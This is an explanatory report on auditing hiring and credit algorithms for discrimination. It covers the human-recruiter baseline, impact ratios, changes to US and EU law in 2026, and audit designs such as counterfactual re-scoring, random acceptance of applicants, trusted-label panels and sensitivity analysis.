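If the version without employment gaps also selects 231 qualified people, the employer loses nothing by using it, and the original tool fails the third standard. But that version misses 21 per cent of qualified applicants from A and 12.5 per cent from B, so it fails the test of equal error rates that the original passed.

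The human baseline and the four-fifths rule can be applied without labels. Labels are needed to compare error rates, and also to search for an alternative, because someone has to show that the alternative works as well as the original. If the labels are the recruiters' own past decisions, a version that selects more people from B will probably score worse, and the employer could honestly report that it had found no equally good alternative.

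### The case for the human baseline

The best argument for the human baseline is that applicants will face one process or the other. If the employer rejects the tool because its ratio of 0.75 is below 0.8, it keeps recruiters whose ratio is 0.65, and group B gets 91 interviews instead of 99.

Waiting for recruiters to improve may not help much. Brookings cites a 2017 review of 28 studies that found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years. Older screening methods are risky too, since cognitive ability tests can produce large racial disparities and the evidence that they work is relatively weak.

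The argument assumes that a smaller gap is fairer, which would be wrong if the groups' qualifications differed enough to explain the recruiters' ratio. An employer comparing the two processes should therefore also check how well the people selected by each one perform.

### One tool at many employers

A recruiter's prejudice affects one employer's applicants, while a vendor may sell the same hiring tool to hundreds of employers. Brookings estimates that hiring algorithms together affect tens of millions of people, so a small bias can harm many of them.

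The comparison with recruiters can also reverse when many employers use the same tool. Suppose everyone in the example applies to five such employers. If the five sets of recruiters decide independently, 88 per cent of people from A and 72 per cent of people from B get at least one interview, a ratio of 0.82. If all five employers buy the same tool and it judges each person the same way every time, only 33 and 25 per cent do, a ratio of 0.75. The tool leaves a smaller relative gap than the recruiters in each decision but a larger one over the whole job search, and far more people from both groups get no interview.

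Five identical tools are an extreme case. Pymetrics builds a different model for each position, and in its data repeated rejections were well above chance but far from total. The objection is a good reason to compare whole job searches as well as single decisions. A vendor can do this across its own clients, though a single employer can't.

### A low bar that few employers have measured

The human baseline is least demanding for the employers that have discriminated most. An employer whose recruiters have a ratio of 0.40 could adopt a tool with a ratio of 0.45, while one whose recruiters have a ratio of 0.95 would have to reject a tool with a ratio of 0.90. This seems backwards if the aim is to reduce inequality, and Wachter and colleagues prefer bias-transforming metrics partly for this reason.

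The low bar matters less if beating the recruiters is only the condition for switching. Once the employer switches, the tool becomes the new baseline, and the next version has to improve on it. The employer should also look for alternatives before it buys. In the example, it should choose the version with a ratio of 0.83 and accept the one with 0.75 only if it can't get the better version.

A more practical objection is that few organisations have measured their own people's performance. Those that have could pick a flattering comparison, such as a year in which their recruiters did unusually badly. An employer can avoid this by choosing the applications for the comparison at random, in advance.

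US employers may soon have fewer records to work with. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the EEOC plans to rescind the requirements in its guidelines on hiring tests that employers keep records of how their procedures affect each group. The EEOC (2026) also proposed in July to end the annual reports in which larger employers state the race and sex of their workforce. Losing these reports would matter less here, because they show who works for a company, not whom its recruiters turned down.

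### Finding a less discriminatory alternative

It is reasonable to expect more of a tool than of a recruiter, because a vendor can test the tool on thousands of applications in an afternoon and change whatever causes a gap. The vendor could drop an input, as in the example, or move the cut-off score. Brookings also suggests changing the outcome the tool predicts or how an employer uses the tool's rankings.

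Changing the outcome an algorithm predicts can greatly change whom it selects. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, discuss the US health software that predicted patients' costs. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra support from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. An auditor who accepted cost as the goal might never have considered this alternative, because a model of medical need would probably predict costs less well.

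Some alternatives are unlawful, such as telling a US lender's model who is a woman so that it stops overcharging women.

The standard also depends on how much performance an employer must give up. If the version without employment gaps found 225 qualified people instead of 231, a strict auditor would call it less effective and pass the original tool. A more lenient auditor might consider missing six qualified people an acceptable loss for raising the ratio to 0.83. The answer should probably depend on how well the employer can measure who is qualified, because a difference of 3 per cent means little if more than 3 per cent of the labels are wrong.

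Ragnedda and Ruiu want every important audit to record who chose the tool's objective, which alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation. That record would help an auditor compare the tool with the human baseline and search for an alternative. Ragnedda and Ruiu expect some people to object that auditors shouldn't decide policy, and reply that whoever chose the objective has already made a policy decision.

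### US employment law

US employment law comes closest to requiring the least discriminatory alternative. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by employers. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to a company that required a high school diploma or an intelligence test, neither of which had much to do with the job. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of such a case today:

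1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact.

In the example, the tool's ratio of 0.75 would probably satisfy the first step, since the gap is too large to put down to chance (z = 2.57). The employer would then need evidence that the tool picks good staff, and the claimant would need to find the version with a ratio of 0.83. At no step could the employer defend the tool by showing that its recruiters were worse. The recruiters could presumably matter only as an alternative to the tool. If they had reached a ratio of 0.85 and picked equally good staff, the claimant could argue that the employer should go back to them.

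The weakness of this procedure is that the claimant has to identify the alternative, which only the vendor can build and test. Brookings notes that claimants would often need hiring data on many other candidates even to prove that an algorithm discriminates.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 would make such cases much harder to win. It treats aptitude tests and similar procedures as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. It also requires specific evidence that the alternative is "equally effective", a phrase it adds in brackets when it quotes the statute.

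The opinion's main argument is that disparate impact liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the city of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam after white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled against New Haven because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that even a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

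On that view, an employer that chose the version with a ratio of 0.83 because of its ratio might be discriminating. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants employers to search for alternatives, but Title VII's third step depends on employers being able to compare practices by their impact. New Haven also took away results that people had already earned, which an employer doesn't do if it compares two versions before anyone applies. The objection probably applies less to the human baseline, because an employer could buy a tool because it is cheaper and more accurate, and check only that it doesn't widen the gap.

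The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains. The law firm Ogletree Deakins says that private claimants and state agencies can still sue under Title VII, and that withdrawing the EEOC's guidelines would remove a protection for employers that have validated their tests.

But federal enforcement has largely stopped. When Burrows chaired the EEOC, the agency began to apply existing law to hiring technology. In a letter to the current chair, Representative Scott cited a September 2025 report that the EEOC would close workers' disparate impact complaints.

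### US credit law

In credit, the CFPB has removed disparate impact from its rules. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the agency published the change on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. The new rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending, does not provide for disparate impact liability. The CFPB had already told Congress that it was looking only for intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

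Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns lenders not to abandon disparate impact analysis, because liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages but not ordinary personal or business loans, so the federal change matters most for products such as the online personal loans that Coots and colleagues audited.

Courts may still change this. The October lawsuit that Rouzer reports is the second against the CFPB over the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Lenders are fighting state rules too. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the industry's claim that New Jersey is forcing lenders towards race-conscious choices, which is much the same argument the Office of Legal Counsel makes.

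### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios for automated hiring tools but sets no minimum. In the example, the employer could publish the tool's ratio of 0.75 and keep using it. The law also doesn't require a comparison with recruiters, so applicants wouldn't learn that the recruiters' ratio was 0.65. An employer that kept its recruiters wouldn't have to publish a ratio. The law therefore makes the less biased process look worse and gives a cautious employer a small reason to avoid that process.

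For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits they could find from July 2023, when the law took effect, to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Of the audits, 53 per cent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

This doesn't mean that half of the tools are biased, because each audit can contain many ratios and a small group can fall below 0.8 by chance. The law requires results by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. An earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues cite found that 96 per cent of the ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. None of the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparing men and women alone. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of the white rate, and the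 rest had no clear pattern.

The published ratios could also be too high. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all of the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If that group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants are unknown, its selection rate lies between

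s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

Suppose the tool selected 45 of 100 known Black applicants and half of the most selected group, and the race of another 50 applicants is unknown. The reported ratio is 0.90, but if all 50 are Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 (if none of them were selected) to 1.27 (if all were). On this kind of assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, and the figure falls to 28 per cent if the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones.

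Although the law doesn't require it, the auditor can narrow the range by counting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If it selected 20 of the 50, the ratio is lowest when all 30 rejected applicants are Black and the 20 selected applicants are not. The ratio is then 45/130 divided by one half, or 0.69. The highest possible ratio is 1.08.

Other problems make some of the audits almost worthless. Employers can rely on data pooled from other companies, so an audit may include few or none of their own decisions. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in some cases a random-number generator produced the scores. For tools that score applicants, the law requires audits to compare each group's share of scores above the median, although an employer may interview only the top tenth.

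Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement by the city when they wrote, and employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their tools. They recommend a public register of audits, more realistic cut-offs and clear penalties. They also say auditors need to examine how a tool interacts with the people who use it. Doing so would be a first step towards a human baseline.

### The EU's AI Act

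The EU's AI Act classes AI systems for hiring as high-risk. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* describes how the Act also covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. Companies that develop high-risk systems will have to check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. They will also have to design each system so that a person can understand its output, avoid relying on it too much and override it.

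These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027. The EU had set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which may help European auditors find out which groups applicants belong to.

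Neither duty sets a maximum gap between groups or requires a comparison with the people who previously made the decisions. A vendor could examine its data carefully and still sell a tool with a ratio of 0.75.

The Act's fundamental-rights impact assessment could more easily include such a comparison. In it, some users of high-risk systems must identify the people affected, assess the risks and plan how to deal with them. Ragnedda and Ruiu would add a question about what would happen without AI. Lenders that score individuals' credit will have to carry out the assessment, but most private employers won't.

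## Which audit designs rely least on human judgement?

None of these laws specifies how an auditor can avoid inheriting bias from the decisions of recruiters and loan officers. Some audit designs don't use those decisions, and others limit how much they can distort the results. The designs that need the least human judgement tend to answer narrow questions or cost a lot.

### Changing one thing in the file

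An auditor can run an algorithm twice on the same application, changing only a signal of group membership, such as the applicant's name or stated sex. If the decision changes, the signal caused it. The auditor doesn't have to know whether the applicant was qualified.

An employer could remember the first version of an applicant's file when reading the second. If an algorithm handles each file separately, the first version doesn't affect its response to the second, so the auditor can compare both responses for every applicant. If the algorithm's answers vary from run to run, as a language model's often do, the auditor should run each version several times.

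Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2020) argue in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* that algorithms require far more specificity than human decisions usually do, which gives investigators more ways to examine them. For example, an auditor can find out what score an applicant would have received without a career break. A recruiter could only guess how they would have judged that applicant, and might give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. But they think legal and regulatory systems need to change before algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. Access is one obstacle, since outsiders can't test a vendor's system this way unless they can run it.

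*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a way to audit single decisions by applicant tracking systems, the software that employers use to sort applications. The auditor divides the inputs into "merit" features, such as education, and protected attributes with their close proxies. The method then resets the protected inputs to the privileged group's values, scores the application again, and flags the decision if the two scores fall on different sides of the cut-off. One applicant's score of 28.1 meant rejection, but with the protected inputs reset it rose to 66.3, enough to advance.

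Barach didn't have access to a real hiring system. The main test used US census records and treated an income above $50,000 as a decision to advance the person. Barach also trained the model under audit, and gave it sex, race and age as inputs. Reviewing the 5 per cent of decisions whose scores changed most on re-scoring found 55 per cent of the people who had lost a place because of those inputs. Selecting people for review by group membership found 6 per cent. The comparison is partly circular, because the same re-scoring defines who lost a place and could be used to list them all.

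Correcting every flagged decision raised women's impact ratio from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. Barach's figures imply that this happened mostly because men lost places. The method flagged 8 per cent of all decisions. Rejections that should have been acceptances made up only 0.9 percentage points of that, and the rest were acceptances that should have been rejections. Reversing them all would cut the share of people who advance from 12.8 to about 6.6 per cent. This is odd, because resetting everyone to the privileged group's values shouldn't make privileged applicants worse off.

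### What a paired test misses

The gap that remained after the corrections came from inputs that Barach had classed as merit, such as education and working hours. A paired test doesn't vary these inputs, so it can't detect a disparity that arises through them.

Suppose an algorithm rejects everyone with an employment gap and accepts everyone else. If 10 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women have such a gap, it selects 90 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women, an impact ratio of 0.78. Yet it passes an audit that changes only the sex on each file, because that change never alters the decision. If the auditor decides that employment gaps are a proxy for sex and adjusts them as well, the same algorithm fails. The result therefore depends on which inputs the auditor treats as proxies, and on whether a changed name clearly signals the group.

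The input may also carry someone else's bias. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) discusses an example by Bohren, Hull and Imas, in which a manager decides whom to hire after seeing a recruiter's evaluations. A manager who treats men and women with the same evaluation equally does not directly discriminate, but the process as a whole still discriminates if the recruiter underrated the women. A paired test would also clear an algorithm that used the recruiter's evaluations in this way. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* adds that audits can't readily cover jobs filled through personal contacts, and that they usually examine single episodes, while discrimination builds up over a lifetime.

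*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring unjustified disparities instead of the effect of race itself. This approach would flag decisions that favour one group over similarly qualified members of another, even if nobody considered group membership. It would catch the rule about employment gaps if people with gaps were just as good at the job. But the auditor has to know who is similarly qualified, including among the people the employer turned down.

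### Accepting some applicants at random

A lender can estimate how many rejected applicants would have repaid by lending to a random sample of them. Suppose 600 borrowers from group B have repaid their loans, and the lender rejected another 1,000 applicants from the group. It lends to a random 100 of those it rejected, and 40 repay, so about 400 of the 1,000 would have repaid. Adding the 600 who did repay gives about 1,000 good borrowers, of whom the lender rejected about 400, a false negative rate of roughly 40 per cent. Doing the same for group A shows whether the lender rejects good borrowers equally often in both groups, without relying on a loan officer's opinion.

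With only 100 loans, the false negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 45 per cent. If the lender loses $700 on each of the 60 defaults and earns $150 on each of the 40 repaid loans, this sample costs it $36,000. Halving the uncertainty would take about four times as many loans and cost four times as much.

Some lenders have made such loans anyway. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) describes an experiment by a digital lender in Nigeria on 46,937 new applicants. The lender automatically approved a random half of them, whatever their credit score, and applied its usual threshold to the rest. The experiment was meant to study borrowers' well-being, but an auditor could use repayment records from the automatically approved half to test the credit score on applicants who would normally have been rejected. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*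 (2019) uses data from the German lender Kreditech on 59,593 micro-loan applications, including about 2,000 from customers who got a loan without any scoring.

Larger loans make this much more expensive. Accepting 1 per cent of the applicants LendingClub rejected in 2012 would have meant about 3,400 extra loans. According to the figures in *Hidden Tails*, 16 per cent of the loans LendingClub issued defaulted, and the rejected applicants would probably have defaulted more often.

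A lender can reduce the cost by sampling more heavily near its cut-off. It might accept 20 per cent of the applicants just below the line and 2 per cent of those far below it, then count each borrower in the first group as 5 people and each in the second as 50. The estimate for the weakest applicants will be less precise, but fewer loans will go to the people they are most likely to harm.

The main ethical limit is the harm to borrowers who default, who are left with a debt and a damaged credit file that makes the next loan harder to get. The Nigerian lender kept this harm small by capping first loans at between $2.75 and $35.75, but a mortgage lender can't make loans that small. It could promise not to pursue people who default, but if borrowers knew this, fewer might repay, and the results would no longer show how they would have treated an ordinary loan.

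In hiring, interviewing applicants at random is easier to justify than offering them jobs at random. An interview takes an hour or two, while a job offer may lead someone to leave a job they could have kept, and may displace a better candidate. But interviewers still decide who passes. Random job offers would fill in the missing performance records, though most of those would still be supervisors' ratings.

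Lenders have cheaper options that need no extra loans. Blattner and Nelson could use repayment of other loans because more than 90 per cent of the mortgage applicants in their sample had at least one loan on their credit report. This method leaves out people who have never borrowed, whom lenders may misjudge most. A profit test is another option, but it examines prices rather than approvals.

### A few hundred trusted labels

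An employer that can't hire at random could pay for a small number of careful judgements, for example from senior recruiters with no time limit. The difficulty is that its ordinary recruiters have judged different applicants, and the panel can't go through them all. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias*, get around this by building a model of each recruiter:

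1. Train a model on each recruiter's past decisions, so that it copies that person's biases.
2. Adjust the model's cut-offs so that the number of men and women it selects is a fixed multiple, c, of the number the recruiter selected. The multiple is the same for every recruiter and both groups.
3. Run every model on the applicants whom the panel has labelled.
4. Compare the shares of qualified men and qualified women that each model selects.

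Suppose the panel finds 50 qualified men and 50 qualified women, and c is 1. One recruiter's model selects 45 of the men and 40 of the women, a gap of 10 percentage points. Another recruiter's model selects 45 of the men and 25 of the women, a gap of 40 points. Both models were applied to the same applicants, so the larger gap can't be due to the second recruiter having seen weaker female applicants.

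Dong and colleagues prove that if the models have the correct form, they rank the recruiters correctly by bias, and dividing each model's gap by c gives the recruiter's own gap. The proof also requires that once the auditor knows the recruiter's decision, the model's prediction adds no information about who is qualified, and vice versa. A model that copies the recruiter imperfectly generally can't meet this condition unless the recruiter's decisions are unrelated to qualifications. A perfect copy would meet it, but real recruiters are too inconsistent to copy perfectly, so the tests are more informative than the theorems.

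The tests used four public datasets with simulated labels and decisions. Dong and colleagues created ten artificial decision-makers that all recognised about 95 per cent of the qualified men but between roughly 50 and 90 per cent of the qualified women. Some versions held women to a higher standard, and others misread a feature, such as women's education. In one test on employee promotions, the method's average error was 8.2 percentage points with 100 trusted labels per group and 4.6 points with 400. Comparing selection rates was off by about 16 points, and a model trained only on the trusted labels was off by 13.5 to 16.7 points.

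The method's error ranged from 3 to 13 points across the tests, and the method nearly always did at least as well as the alternatives. That is accurate enough to distinguish a recruiter with a 40-point gap from one with a 10-point gap, but not to find small biases reliably. No real recruiters took part in the tests. The method also assumes that recruiters receive similar mixes of applicants, which would be false if an employer sent all its engineering applications to one person.

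This method still relies on the panel's judgement. If the panel's members undervalue women for the same reasons as the recruiters, the method won't detect the bias they share. Because of this risk, Dong and colleagues reject majority votes among the recruiters and want panels to work under conditions that reduce bias. The employer can also run its hiring algorithm on the panel's applicants and use the labels to compare it with the recruiters on the same people, a comparison most studies lack.

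### How many wrong labels would change the result?

If the only labels are recruiters' decisions, an auditor can still work out how wrong those labels would have to be to overturn a finding. This is called sensitivity analysis, and Fogliato and colleagues derive the formulas for it.

Suppose recruiters rejected 70 applicants from group B, and an algorithm selects 20 of them. The measured false positive rate is 20/70, or 29 per cent. If k of those 20 were in truth qualified, the rate is really

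(20 − k) / (70 − k),

which falls from 29 per cent to 0 as k rises from 0 to 20. But the recruiters' mistakes might instead be among the 50 people whom the algorithm also rejected. The 20 selections would then all still be errors, out of a smaller number of unqualified applicants, and the rate would be 20/(70 − k).

| Qualified people among the 70 | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
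| 0 | 29% | 29% |
| 5 | 23% | 31% |
| 10 | 17% | 33% |
| 20 | 0% | 40% |

Suppose group A's labels are correct and its false positive rate is 10 per cent, so the algorithm seems to favour B. For B's true rate to be lower than A's, the recruiters must have wrongly rejected at least 15 of the 70, all among the 20 the algorithm selected. An auditor who finds this implausible can still conclude that the algorithm favours B.

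The auditor has to judge how many labels could be wrong, but not which ones, because these bounds cover every possible choice. Sariola and colleagues, by contrast, had to choose which callbacks to change when they repaired the labels from the résumé experiment.

However, the bounds can be very wide. COMPAS, the criminal risk score, ranks a white defendant who was rearrested above one who wasn't rearrested about 69 per cent of the time. If an extra 5 per cent of white defendants reoffended without getting caught, the true figure could be from 63 to 76 per cent. If an extra 12 per cent did, it could be from 51 to 84 per cent, or from almost useless to very good. Assuming that mistakes are random within each group narrows the bounds, but the auditor has to defend that assumption.

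A few errors can overturn a finding. COMPAS passes a standard test of calibration by race, but it would fail if 20 white defendants with a score of 8 out of 10 had reoffended undetected. A score that Fogliato and colleagues built from Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk, but this apparent bias could disappear if 6.9 per cent of white reoffenders had escaped arrest. Both calculations assume that the errors fall where they would do most to change the result, so they show only that the findings could be wrong.

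### Finding biased labels without correct ones

An auditor may also be able to detect label bias from the labels themselves. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, the study of algorithms that trace outlines, trains a model on four-fifths of the images and uses it to predict the labels of the rest, repeating the process until every image has a prediction. It then counts the pixels where a confident prediction differs from the label. If these suspected errors are more common in one group, that group's labels may be biased.

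In the main test, the researchers shrank the outlines on some pictures of women and left those of men unchanged. The rate of suspected errors in the women's labels was 3.1 per cent with no pictures altered, 9.3 per cent with a quarter altered and 15.0 per cent with half altered. The rate for men stayed around 3 per cent. The method also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small.

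Altering every picture of a woman weakened the signal, because the model had no correct outlines of women to learn from and learned the shrunken ones as normal. The same would probably happen in hiring. If recruiters reject some women with career breaks and accept others who are equally good, a model may confidently predict acceptance for some of the women they rejected. If recruiters reject every woman with a career break, the model will learn that rule and predict rejection too.

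Disagreement can also have causes other than faulty labels. On photographs of skin lesions, the rate of suspected errors was already 27.2 per cent for darker skin and 13.9 per cent for lighter skin before the researchers altered anything. The labels for darker skin may have been worse, or the lesions may have been harder to outline.

There is also some direct evidence against using this approach to measure recruiters' bias. Dong and colleagues tested confident learning, the technique that the image study adapts, on their simulated decision-makers. Its estimates were off by about 18 to 25 points, usually worse than comparing selection rates. The technique assumes that errors are random among cases with the same correct answer, which isn't true if recruiters make more mistakes about women. A large difference in suspected errors is a good reason to pay for some trusted labels, but a small one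 doesn't show that the recruiters are unbiased.
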